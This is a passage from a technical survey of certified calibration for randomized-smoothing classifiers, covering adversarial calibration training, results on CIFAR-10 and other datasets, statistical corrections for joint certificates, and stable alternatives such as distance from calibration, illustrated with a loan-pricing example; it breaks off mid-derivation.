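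Consider a classifier whose confidence changes little when its input is perturbed. It gives each prediction a score of 0.70, and seven of ten predictions are correct. Perturbation can move the score only between 0.693 and 0.703. No bin edge falls within that interval, and the worst-case calibration error is below 0.01.

Błasiok and colleagues propose a measure without such jumps, the distance from calibration. It is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. If every confidence moves by at most $d$, the distance can grow by at most $d$. For the flat classifier at 0.80, it starts at 0 and stays below 0.01 under any attack that the certified limits allow, and proving this requires no solver. However, there is no obvious efficient way to compute the distance for an ordinary model.

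For users who have to keep the binned ECE, they recommend shifting all the bin edges by the same random amount and adding the average bin width to the result. Shifting the edges can change a certificate substantially. With edges at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the exact maximum for the flat classifier at 0.80 drops from 0.33 to below 0.01, before the bin width is added.

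## 2025: training models for better certified calibration

Better solvers and tighter limits make the reported worst-case calibration error more accurate, but they don't change the network. To lower the error itself, the lender has to train the network differently. In 2025 Emde and colleagues proposed adversarial calibration training (ACT) for this purpose. ACT adapts SmoothAdv, a training method that Salman and colleagues designed in 2019 to raise certified accuracy.

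### SmoothAdv: attacking the average

Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier was not enough to get strong certificates, because the certificate covers the smoothed classifier. They therefore attacked the smoothed classifier directly. For an input $x$ with true class $y$, SmoothAdv looks for the perturbation

$$\gamma^* = \arg\max_{\|\gamma\|_2 \le \epsilon}\; -\ln \mathbb{E}\bigl[f_y(x+\gamma+\eta)\bigr]$$

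where $\epsilon$ is the longest perturbation allowed during training. The quantity being maximized is the cross-entropy loss of the average score. Cohen and colleagues had suggested maximizing the average of the losses, $\mathbb{E}[-\ln f_y(x+\gamma+\eta)]$, and found the resulting attacks ineffective.

Suppose one perturbation gives the true class a score of 0.99 on half the noisy copies and 0.01 on the other half, while another gives it 0.4 on every copy. The first has the higher average loss, 2.31 against 0.92, because the scores of 0.01 dominate it. But the average score is 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the second does more harm to the smoothed classifier and is the one SmoothAdv selects.

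During training, Salman and colleagues make between one and eight noisy copies of each input and use them to estimate the gradient of the loss. They move the input up to ten steps in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the perturbation within $\epsilon$. Then they add the same noise to the attacked input and adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the resulting copies. Reusing the noise appears to stabilize the attack.

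The guarantee still comes from the certificate computed after training, since the training itself proves nothing about the network. On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy rose from Cohen and colleagues' 43% to 58% at radius 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5.

### Perturbations that harm calibration

ACT keeps the cross-entropy loss for adjusting the weights and changes only the choice of perturbation:

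$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\ln \bar f_{\theta,y_n}(x_n+\gamma_n^*), \qquad \gamma^* = \arg\max_{\|\gamma_n\|_2\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}\bigl(\bar f_\theta(x_1+\gamma_1),\dots,\bar f_\theta(x_N+\gamma_N)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $N$ for the number of inputs in a training batch. Brier-ACT uses the Brier score as the calibration loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}}$, and ACCE-ACT uses the binned calibration error of the batch.

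Brier-ACT is close to SmoothAdv. With two classes, its squared error is $(1-p)^2$ whether or not the prediction is correct, where $p$ is the smoothed score of the true class. This error and SmoothAdv's cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, both grow as $p$ falls, so the two methods search for the same perturbation. Brier-ACT would therefore change nothing for the lender's model.

With more than two classes, cross-entropy loss and the Brier score can rank perturbations differently. Suppose two perturbations of a photograph both cut the true class's probability to 0.30, but one leaves the two rival classes at 0.35 each and the other leaves them at 0.65 and 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is the same in both cases, but the Brier score is worse in the second, where the network is more confident in a wrong answer.

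ACCE-ACT can push a prediction in the opposite direction from Brier-ACT. For example, if the bin from 0.8 to 1 holds ten predictions with confidence 0.85 and nine are correct, their accuracy is 0.90 and the network is slightly underconfident. A Brier attack lowers the confidence of the nine correct predictions and raises that of the wrong one. An attack on the calibration error that stays within the bin lowers the confidence of all ten, because this widens the gap between the bin's accuracy and its mean confidence.

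### One step of ACCE-ACT

ACCE-ACT finds its perturbations with the same kind of solver that computes the ACCE, but it searches over changes to the inputs instead of confidences. For one batch, the training step runs as follows:

1. Set every perturbation to zero and spread every prediction evenly over the bins.
2. Run a few noisy copies of each input through the network to estimate the confidences, record which predictions are correct, and use the mean-only limits to decide which bins each prediction can reach.
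3. Move the perturbations to raise the calibration error under the current bin assignments, and shorten any that exceed $\epsilon$.
4. Update the assignments and the solver's penalties.
5. Estimate the confidences again and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the chosen number of attack steps is complete.
6. Adjust the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed inputs.

The even start has a consequence that Emde and colleagues do not discuss. When every prediction belongs equally to all $M$ bins, each bin's total is the same, and the calibration error reduces to

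$$\frac{1}{N}\left|\,\sum_{n=1}^{N}(c_n - z_n)\right|$$

This is the gap between the accuracy of the whole batch and its mean confidence. The first attack step therefore pushes every confidence down if the batch is underconfident and up if it is overconfident. Some of the runs used only one attack step, so their attacks pushed the confidences in all bins in the same direction. The longest attacks had only 20 steps, while the solver can need up to 3,000 rounds to converge when it evaluates a network.

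ACCE-ACT needs large batches. In a batch of one, the calibration error is the distance between one confidence and 0 or 1, and ACCE-ACT raises the same error as Brier-ACT. In a batch of 256 with 15 bins, a bin holds about 17 predictions. If their true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the attack may treat a well-calibrated bin as badly underconfident or overconfident. Emde and colleagues used batches of 2,048 on CIFAR-10, which reduces the standard error to about 3 points.

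An ACCE attack took 3.4% longer than a SmoothAdv attack on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% longer on ImageNet, because most of the time goes into computing gradients through the network. Fine-tuning all the networks took about 350 GPU hours, and certifying them with randomized smoothing took 2,200.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Emde and colleagues certified 22 pretrained networks released by Salman and colleagues and chose one to three to fine-tune for each radius. These included the network with the highest certified accuracy and, at larger radii, two that were less accurate but better calibrated. They fine-tuned each one for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with 16 settings per method. For each radius, they reported the best calibration figures among all the networks within 3 percentage points of the highest certified accuracy.

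They also fine-tuned the same starting networks with SmoothAdv as a control. The table gives all results in percent, with the Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better.

| Training | ACCE, R = 0.05 | ACCE, R = 0.2 | ACCE, R = 0.5 | ACCE, R = 1.0 | CBS, R = 0.5 | CBS, R = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, as released | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 | 28.88 | 36.25 |
| SmoothAdv, fine-tuned (control) | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 | 20.86 | 31.89 |
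| Brier-ACT | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 | 19.38 | 32.54 |
| ACCE-ACT | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 | 20.94 | 24.87 |

At the two smallest radii, all the fine-tuned networks have an ACCE within 0.2 points of one another. At $R = 1.0$, ACCE-ACT lowers the ACCE from 56.36% to 47.08% and the certified Brier score from 36.25 to 24.87. The control accounts for much of this:

| Measure | Total gain of ACCE-ACT | Gain of the control | Difference |
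|---|---|---|---|
| ACCE, R = 0.5 | 7.14 | 6.58 | 0.56 |
| ACCE, R = 1.0 | 9.28 | 4.65 | 4.63 |
| CBS, R = 0.5 | 7.94 | 8.02 | −0.08 |
| CBS, R = 1.0 | 11.38 | 4.36 | 7.02 |

The control, which is more training with the old objective, gives 92% of the improvement in ACCE and all of the improvement in the Brier score at $R = 0.5$. At $R = 1.0$, it gives half and 38%, respectively. Brier-ACT does slightly better than the control at $R = 0.5$ and slightly worse at $R = 1.0$, as expected because the two attacks are so similar. Emde and colleagues find the control's success unsurprising because the cross-entropy loss also rewards well-calibrated confidence.

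The new objective may not account for the whole difference at $R = 1.0$ either. The control used Brier-ACT's settings, with batches of 256 and at most four attack steps, while ACCE-ACT used batches of 2,048 and up to 20 steps. With 50,000 training images, ten epochs come to about 1,950 weight updates for the control and 240 for ACCE-ACT. Emde and colleagues report no control with ACCE-ACT's batch size and attack length, so it is unknown how much of the 4.63 points these settings explain.

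The advantage at $R = 1.0$ does not depend on the solver, though. Every ACCE is an error that the certified intervals allow, so the worst-case calibration error over those intervals is at least 51.71% for each control network in the accuracy range. For the ACCE-ACT network with a certified Brier score of 0.2487, it is at most the square root of that score, or 49.9%. This network's worst case is therefore lower than that of every control network in the range, apart from sampling error in the limits.

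#### Choosing the best of many runs

Each figure is the best result from a group of networks, and the groups differ in size. At $R = 1.0$, only four of the released networks fall in the accuracy range, while each fine-tuning method had 48 runs from three starting networks. The best of 48 runs would look better than the best of four even if fine-tuning only changed the results at random. Emde and colleagues chose the best networks on the same test images used for the reported figures, so a lender that repeated the training should expect somewhat worse results. The comparison between ACCE-ACT and the control is fairer because both had the same number of runs.

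The comparison also depends on the cutoff for certified accuracy. At $R = 0.5$ the range starts at 56%, which excludes a released network with a certified accuracy of 55.2% that already had an ACCE of 41.34%, lower than ACCE-ACT's 42.16%. But fine-tuning can improve certified calibration without reducing certified accuracy. When Emde and colleagues fine-tuned the most accurate released network for this radius, its ACCE fell by 7.5 points and its certified accuracy rose by 1.5 points. At $R = 1.0$, the ACCE of the most accurate network fell by 12 points with no loss of accuracy.

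#### How much error remains

An ACCE of 47% is still very large, since it would allow the lender's average confidence to be off by 47 percentage points on the applications it can certify. Much of this error comes from the certificate, and no training could remove that part. With 100,000 noisy copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, the highest confidence that the distribution-based bound can guarantee at $R = 1.0$ is 0.69. Even a network that is always right and fully confident would therefore have a worst-case calibration error of 31% over its certified intervals.

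The best ACCE-ACT network almost certainly uses $\sigma = 0.5$, since the only starting network with more noise certified 30.4% of images at this radius, below the required 35%. If so, training reduced the error above the 31% floor from about 25 points to 16. Taking a million noisy copies instead of 100,000 would lower the floor to 19%.

Emde and colleagues point out that ACCE-ACT's error at $R = 1.0$ is lower than the released networks' 49.30% error at $R = 0.5$. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the released networks in the accuracy range at $R = 0.5$ use $\sigma = 0.25$, so $R/\sigma$ is 2 in both cases and the same scores would get equally wide intervals.

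### Other datasets

Emde and colleagues repeated the experiment on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The table gives the ACCE in percent at $R = 1.0$.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy | SmoothAdv | Brier-ACT | ACCE-ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 60 to 63 | 48.03 | 48.03 | 43.78 |
| SVHN | 27 to 30 | 60.18 | 61.98 | 49.68 |
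| CIFAR-100 | 15 to 18 | 60.46 | 55.88 | 53.11 |
| ImageNet | 44 to 47 | 66.09 | 64.29 | 64.99 |

ACCE-ACT gains 4 to 11 points on the first three datasets, and its certified Brier score also improves by a large margin, falling from 41.64 to 26.08 on SVHN, for example. Emde and colleagues report no fine-tuned control for any of these datasets. On CIFAR-10 the control achieved half of the gain in ACCE at this radius, so these gains cannot all be credited to the new objective. The tests are also small, with 500 images each, and on CIFAR-100 only 75 to 90 of those images have a correct, certified label at $R = 1.0$.

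The effect on ImageNet is slight. The best result, 64.23%, is a 1.86-point improvement over SmoothAdv. It came from a variant of ACCE-ACT that also includes the calibration error in the loss used to adjust the weights.

Emde and colleagues used only 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph in this comparison to save computation. With that few copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, even a perfect network would have a worst-case error of 47% over its intervals at $R = 1.0$. The one SmoothAdv network in this accuracy range had an ACCE of 54.24% when they chose their starting networks, apparently with 100,000 copies. So the smaller sample probably added about 12 points, roughly six times as much as the training removed.

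### The trade-off with certified accuracy

Emde and colleagues found that networks with higher certified accuracy tend to have better certified calibration at small radii but worse certified calibration at large radii. Four of Salman and colleagues' networks, all trained with ten attack steps and two noisy copies per input, show this pattern on CIFAR-10. All results are in percent.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Training radius $\epsilon$ | Certified accuracy, R = 0.05 | Certified accuracy, R = 1.0 | ACCE, R = 1.0 |
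|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.1 | 32.6 | 51.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 61.0 | 36.1 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 52.6 | 37.2 | 64.6 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 43.1 | 30.4 | 46.7 |

With $\sigma$ fixed at 0.5, longer perturbations in training raise certified accuracy at $R = 1.0$ by 4.6 points but raise the ACCE by 13.6. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the ACCE by 18 points, because the certified intervals depend on $R/\sigma$, but it also lowers certified accuracy at both radii. A lender choosing among these networks has to decide how many applications to leave without a certified label to get more reliable prices on the rest.

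Emde and colleagues suggest that certified accuracy at large radii rewards a wide lead over the runner-up class, which can make a network overconfident, but they leave the cause to future work. Underconfidence is another possibility, since adversarial training made their ImageNet network underconfident in the attack experiments. A label can be stable in the vote even if its average score is modest, and the lower bound on such a score falls sharply at a large radius. A network that certifies more images at $R = 1.0$ probably has more of these borderline cases in its evaluated set.

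### Training that shapes confidence for other ends

Several other methods adjust the confidence of a smoothed classifier to enlarge its certified radii. In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) noticed that smoothed classifiers are often more confident on attacked images than on the originals. For a CIFAR-10 network with $\sigma = 0.5$, the true class won 66.4% of the votes on an average unaltered image, while the leading wrong class won 82.0% after an attack of length 5.0. They argued that these overconfident regions reduce the certified radii of nearby images.

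SmoothMix attacks an input $x$ without a fixed limit on length, which gives a distant input $\tilde x$. It then trains the network on a mixture of the two, with a target that moves towards complete uncertainty:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,\tilde x, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\bar f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is random, between 0 and 1/2, and $K$ is the number of classes. For an applicant with a smoothed "repay" score of 0.9 and $\lambda = 0.4$, the target score at the mixed application is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

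On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, a version of SmoothMix that also trains on one-step attacks had a certified accuracy of 19.8% at radius 1.75, compared with 16.1% for the best earlier method. Its accuracy at radius zero was lower, 61.8% against 64.3%. Jeong and colleagues used the term "confidence-calibrated" in the paper's title but did not measure the ECE or the Brier score. Lower confidence far from the training images may or may not make the confidence on ordinary images more accurate.

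*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that larger radii bring better calibration. Many papers compare training methods by the average certified radius, which counts a wrong prediction as a radius of zero. At $\sigma = 1$, raising the correct class's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.7 to its radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image.

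On CIFAR-10, they found that SmoothAdv, SmoothMix and similar methods produced more vote shares close to 0 or 1 than plain training on noisy images. These methods did better on easy images and worse on hard ones. If nearly all the votes on a hard image go to one wrong class, the certificate will guarantee a wrong label, probably with high confidence. Such predictions can greatly increase the worst-case Brier score.

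*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) uses smoothed confidence as a proxy for robustness, so that training can treat each image differently. It leaves the link with calibration to future research. In Sun and colleagues' comparison at $\sigma = 0.5$, this method had the highest average radius, 0.76 against 0.68 for SmoothAdv, but it also favoured easy images the most. At the end of training, an easy image influenced the model's weights 4.28 times as strongly as a hard one, compared with 0.45 times in plain noise training.

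No later work appears to have trained networks for certified calibration. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on certified training, evaluates its networks by ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Fillioux and colleagues address calibration under perturbation, but for networks that are already trained. Emde and colleagues suggest that future work could instead use the worst-case confidences over the dataset as targets for the attacks used in training.

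## 2025 and 2026: from a test set to the population

The CCE is the largest binned ECE that perturbations could cause on one fixed test set. Suppose a lender has computed this maximum exactly from the certified intervals of 2,000 past loans, but wants to know how well calibrated its confidences will be for next year's applicants. Some of the intervals may be wrong, because the lender estimated each one from random noise. The 2,000 loans are also only a sample of its customers. Finally, the binned ECE can jump when a confidence changes only slightly, so the result for one set of loans can be a poor guide to the result for a nearly identical set.

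### Intervals that must all hold at once

Emde and colleagues allow each confidence interval a 0.001 chance of being false, and on CIFAR-10 they search the intervals of 2,000 images together. If failures are independent and each has the full probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one interval is false is

$$1 - 0.999^{2000} = 0.86$$

Each image also needs a label certificate, which has a 0.001 chance of failure, and counting both raises the chance of at least one failure to 98%. The true chance is probably lower because the statistical corrections are conservative, but the lender cannot claim a 99.9% probability that all 2,000 intervals hold at once.

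It can restore that claim by dividing $\alpha$ by 2,000, which is called the Bonferroni correction. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of at least one false interval is at most 2,000 × 0.001/2,000 = 0.001. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* applies this correction within a single input, to cover the vote shares of all classes at once, and notes that it remains valid when the tests depend on each other.

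A smaller $\alpha$ loosens the bound only slightly, because the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz correction that Kumar and colleagues use depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm. The table uses $n = 100{,}000$ noisy copies and a joint failure probability of 0.001. The third column gives the lower limit for the earlier applicant whose copies score 0.6 or 1.0, and the last column gives the highest confidence that the distribution-based bound can guarantee for any network.

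| Inputs covered jointly | Correction | Applicant's lower limit, $R = \sigma$ | Highest guaranteed confidence, $R = 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0062 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 | 0.0087 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0103 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Dividing $\alpha$ in the same way for the label certificates lowers the largest radius they can certify at $\sigma = 0.25$ from 0.95 to 0.91. The lender has to divide by the number of inputs it tried to certify, including those that failed, because false certificates can only occur among the inputs that passed. If it tried 3,000 applications to certify 2,000, the correction is 0.0088.

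Another option is to accept a few false intervals and bound their number. Cohen and colleagues did this for certified accuracy with Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent random variables is likely to exceed its expected value. For 2,000 intervals with $\alpha = 0.001$, at most nine are false, with probability 99.9%. One false interval can change the ECE by at most 2/2,000, so adding 0.009 to the maximum over the intervals covers all nine. This loosens the bound by the same amount at every radius, whereas dividing $\alpha$ loosens it more as the radius grows, so accepting a few false intervals is probably better at large radii.

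### Estimating calibration error from finite data

Even without an attack, the binned ECE of a test set can be higher or lower than the classifier's true calibration error. It can be too high because of sampling error, which more data removes. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, their measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.04, so a bin containing them has an average gap of about 0.03 when the true gap is zero. The binned ECE can also be too low, even with unlimited data, because errors within a bin can cancel. If predictions at 0.65 are correct 75% of the time and an equal number at 0.75 are correct 65% of the time, a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has a mean confidence and an accuracy of 0.70 each. The binned error is then 0, although every confidence is off by 0.10.

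Ciosek and colleagues, in a paper presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, bound the error without bins. For a binary classifier with score $s$, let $\eta(s)$ be the true probability of the outcome among inputs with that score. The calibration error is then

$$\text{CE} = \mathbb{E}\,|s - \eta(s)|$$

No method can estimate this without some assumption about $\eta$. Even continuity is too weak, because a continuous $\eta$ can oscillate so fast that any estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount however much data it gets.

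#### Assuming bounded variation

The first result assumes that the total variation of $\eta$, the sum of all its rises and falls between scores 0 and 1, is at most a known number $V$. If a higher score always means a higher chance of repayment, $V = 1$ is enough. That is plausible for a trained classifier, but no finite sample can verify it.

The method splits the loans into two parts. On the first part, it fits a step function $\hat\eta$ to the outcomes, with a penalty on the size of the steps. On the second part, it averages $|s - \hat\eta(s)|$. The upper bound is this average plus allowances for the average's sampling error and for the distance between $\hat\eta$ and $\eta$. The allowances are large for small datasets. With 5,000 loans in the first part, $V = 1$, a fitted function that also has total variation 1, and an error probability of 0.01 for each step of the proof, the allowance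 for extending the fit from those loans to the population is alone 0.07.

#### Adding noise to the score

The second result needs no assumption about the original classifier because Ciosek and colleagues modify it, replacing each score with a random one nearby, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution of width $h$. This averages out any sharp features of $\eta$, and they prove that its slope is then at most $1/(2h)$ and its second derivative at most $3/(2h^2)$. With these limits, a weighted average of nearby outcomes estimates $\eta$ with a computable error.

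They tested $h = 1/64$ on film reviews, spam messages and CIFAR images, and it had almost no effect on how well the classifiers ranked positive examples above negative ones. But the lender also uses the predicted risk to set interest rates. At this width the random shift has a standard deviation of about 0.025, which can easily turn a default risk of 10% into 7.5% or 12.5%. The break-even interest rate would then be 8.1% or 14.3% instead of 11.1%, and two identical applications could get different prices. The bound also covers only the classifier with the added noise.

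#### How much data it takes

With about 10 million samples, the second method gives an upper bound within about 0.02 of the true error, though the paper's limitations section gives a figure nearer 0.01. Ten million is eight times the number of mortgages in Abdymomunov and colleagues' loan-pricing study. In theory, the gap between the bound and the true error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so it would be about 0.2 with 10,000 loans. For the bounded-variation method, the theoretical gap shrinks more slowly, with the fourth root of the sample size.

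Ciosek and colleagues also tested the usual binned estimate on four artificial calibration functions for which they knew the true calibration error. The estimate was very competitive on three. On the fourth, its error was large and did not fall as the data grew. A lender cannot tell from its own data which case it is in.

Neither result covers attacks on the input. Both take the scores as given, so they describe next year's applicants only if nobody alters an application to change its score. Extending them to attacks is difficult because the ECE can jump when confidences change slightly. Even if the ECE is proven to be 0.03 on clean inputs and no confidence can move by more than 0.01, the ECE under attack could still be 0.5.

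### A measure that does not jump

The distance from calibration of Błasiok and colleagues has no such jumps, so it can be combined with certified intervals. Write $z_n$ for the clean confidence of input $n$ and $c_n$ for its correctness. A list of confidences $g$ is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives any value $v$, a share $v$ is correct. The distance is then

$$d(z) = \min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} |z_n - g_n|$$

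The following bound on the distance under attack is a derivation from this definition, not a published theorem.

Let $z'$ be the confidences after an attack, with $l_n \le z'_n \le u_n$. The label certificates fix every $c_n$, so the same lists are calibrated before and after the attack. Take the calibrated list $g$ nearest to $z$. By the triangle inequality, $|z'_n - g_n| \le |z'_n - z_n| + |z_n - g_n|$ for every input. Averaging over the inputs gives

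$$d(z') \;\le\; d(z) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max(u_n - z_n,\; z_n - l_n)$$

The second term is the farthest the attacker can move the confidences, on average. It involves no bins or solver. The lender can use its sampled estimates in place of the exact smoothed confidences, because the argument works with any starting list of confidences.

#### The five loans

A list that gives all five loans a confidence of 0.60 is calibrated, since three of the five predictions are correct. The classifier's confidences average 0.82, so this list is 0.22 away from them. Every calibrated list averages 0.60, the accuracy, so none is nearer and the clean distance is 0.22.

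With mean-only limits at $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.05$, the largest possible movements are:

| Applicant | Clean confidence | Certified interval | Largest movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.926 to 0.967 | 0.024 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.860 to 0.931 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.799 to 0.892 | 0.051 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.682 to 0.809 | 0.068 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.574 to 0.721 | 0.076 |

They average 0.052, so the worst-case distance is at most 0.272. A sharper bound skips the clean confidences and measures from the calibrated list to the far end of each interval:

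$$d(z') \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\bigl(|u_n - g_n|,\; |g_n - l_n|\bigr)$$

Using 0.60 for every loan gives a bound of 0.264. An attacker who could push all five confidences to their upper limits would reach exactly that value, so no smaller bound is valid for these intervals. The largest binned ECE over the same intervals was 0.387.

### What the distance gives up

The distance measures something weaker than the ECE, so its lower figure is not a tighter bound on the same quantity. For the two earlier applicants with predictions of 0.499 and 0.501, the distance is at most 0.001, although the ECE without bins is about 0.5. A small distance means that some calibrated set of prices lies close to the lender's own. Over the whole loan book, the gap between average confidence and accuracy is also never more than the distance. But a small distance does not show that 90% of the predictions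 made with confidence 0.90 are correct, and a lender that must report a binned ECE can't report the distance instead.

The clean distance can also be hard to compute. Qiao (2026), in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance*, proves that exact computation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Qiao also gives an exact algorithm for an easier case, a test set in which every input has equal weight and one known outcome. It takes about $N^4$ steps, or 16 trillion for 2,000 loans. The bound above only requires an upper limit on the clean distance, and any calibrated list provides one. Błasiok and colleagues' proofs suggest a simple choice of list, made by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. With bins of width 0.2, this gives an upper limit of 0.22 for the five loans, which is also the exact distance.

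#### The distance on a test set can be too low

The following example adapts one from Błasiok and colleagues. A model predicts repayment with probability 0.4 for half of all applicants and 0.6 for the other half. In fact, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second repay. If nothing else in the application helps to predict repayment, the nearest calibrated model predicts 0.5 for everyone, a distance of 0.10 from the original model.

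Suppose a test set of 1,000 loans matches these frequencies, and no two applications are alike. Someone who knows the outcomes can calibrate the predictions on this test set by moving 100 repaid loans from 0.4 to 0.6 and 100 defaulted loans from 0.6 to 0.4. Exactly 40% of the loans at 0.4 are then repaid, and 60% of those at 0.6. The average change is 200 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.04, less than half the true distance.

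Qiao shows that this asymmetry is general. A sample of order $1/\varepsilon^3$ is enough to keep the test-set distance from exceeding the true distance by more than $\varepsilon$. Preventing an underestimate requires a sample that grows at least with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs or detailed loan applications. An upper bound on future error fails if the distance is underestimated, so the test-set distance cannot provide such a bound.

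#### Two routes to future applicants

Ciosek and colleagues' results offer a way around this. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the distance is never larger than the ECE without bins, so an upper bound on the clean calibration error also bounds the clean distance. Ciosek and colleagues' proofs use only pairs of a score and a yes-or-no outcome, so the lender can use the confidence as the score and whether the prediction is correct as the outcome. Adding the average movement to the bound then covers attacks on future applicants whose labels are certified.

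For example, suppose the bounded-variation method certifies a clean error of at most 0.06. On 50,000 further applications, the largest movements average 0.052, and Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.008 for sampling. The worst-case distance for future applicants is then at most 0.12, apart from a few thousandths for false certificates. Bounding the clean error requires the most computation, since smoothing 10 million loans with 100,000 noisy copies each would take a trillion runs of the network.

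The second route uses the smooth calibration error, which needs much less data:

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[w(z)\,(c - z)\bigr]$$

Here $w$ is any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by at most $d$ when the confidence changes by $d$. Without this slope limit, $w$ could switch sign between any two confidences, and the maximum would be the ECE. Moving a confidence by $d$ changes $w(z)$ and $c - z$ by at most $d$ each, so their product changes by at most $2d$. The worst case under attack is then at most the clean value plus twice the average movement.

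According to Qiao, a sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to estimate the clean value to within $\varepsilon$, and a linear program can compute it. The smooth error, like the distance, is a weaker measure than the ECE.

### Label-free certificates

In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (October 2026), Kato found the same conflict between exactness and stability in a different problem. Kato's certificates use no outcomes and do not involve attacks. They apply to models that answer related questions separately, such as "Will this applicant repay?" and "Will this applicant default?", and they prove a lower bound on calibration error, whereas the CCE is an upper bound.

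A bettor bets against the model at the odds implied by its own probabilities. If the bettor still profits on average when every applicant's outcome is the one least favourable to the bettor, the model's answers cannot all be calibrated, and the average profit is a lower bound on the calibration error. In the exact certificate, the stake on each question can be any function of the model's answer to it.

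Suppose there are two equally common kinds of applicant. The model assigns "repay" a probability of 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second, and assigns "default" a probability of 0.5 for both. If the first kind always defaults and the second always repays, the probabilities for both "repay" and "default" are calibrated, since half of all applicants default. These outcomes are possible, so the exact certificate is 0.

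If the two "default" answers move slightly apart, to $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$, each value belongs to a single kind of applicant, and the answers to the two questions contradict each other for both kinds. The exact certificate then jumps from 0 to $1/4 + \varepsilon/2$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.005, rounding the answers to two decimals returns it to 0.

Kato stabilizes the certificate by limiting how fast a stake can change with the answer, as in the smooth calibration error. With a maximum slope of $H$, the certificate for this example becomes $(1/4 + \varepsilon/2)\min(1, H\varepsilon)$:

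| $\varepsilon$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact certificate | 0 | 0.251 | 0.252 | 0.275 |
| Stabilized certificate, $H = 10$ | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.138 |

The stabilized certificate changes by at most $1 + H$ times the average change in the answers. Kato proves that every continuous certificate has a similar drawback, because none can stay within a fixed factor of the exact one. For any $H$ above zero, however, the stabilized certificate is positive whenever the exact one is, so it proves a smaller error but still proves that some error exists. This holds when the distribution of answers is known exactly. When the distribution is estimated from a sample, detecting a small certificate may require a large sample.

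In a preregistered study of four models on two datasets, Kato obtained positive stabilized certificates for seven of the eight model-dataset pairs, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. The eighth pair did not pass the pilot test. A certificate of zero would not have shown that a model was calibrated, because a model can give perfectly consistent answers that are unrelated to the outcomes.

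## October 2026: calibration bounds for ordinary pretrained models

Calibration bounds based on smoothing require thousands of noisy copies of every input and usually a network trained on noisy inputs. A hospital that uses an existing image classifier may not be able to provide either. Fillioux and colleagues proposed CalCErt for such cases. It leaves the pretrained classifier unchanged and calculates an upper limit on the calibration error in each confidence bin.

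The 2026 thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* argues that in medical imaging, reliable confidence is as crucial as the predictions themselves. A doctor who sees a diagnosis with confidence 0.85 wants to know how often diagnoses at about that level are right, and an average over the whole dataset, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), may not tell her. If 5% of scans fall in a bin where confidence is off by 0.40, that bin adds only 0.02 to the ECE.

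### A bound with three terms

For the images in bin $k$, let $A_k(\gamma)$ be the true accuracy and $P_k(\gamma)$ the mean confidence after a perturbation $\gamma$. Let $\hat A_k$ and $\hat P_k$ be the accuracy and mean confidence measured on unaltered validation images. By the triangle inequality,

$$|A_k(\gamma) - P_k(\gamma)| \;\le\; |A_k(\gamma) - \hat A_k| + |\hat A_k - \hat P_k| + |\hat P_k - P_k(\gamma)|$$

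The middle term is the measured miscalibration of the bin. Fillioux and colleagues limit the accuracy term with Hoeffding's inequality and the confidence term with a Lipschitz constant $L_k$ for the confidence. With $m_k$ validation images in the bin, the limit is

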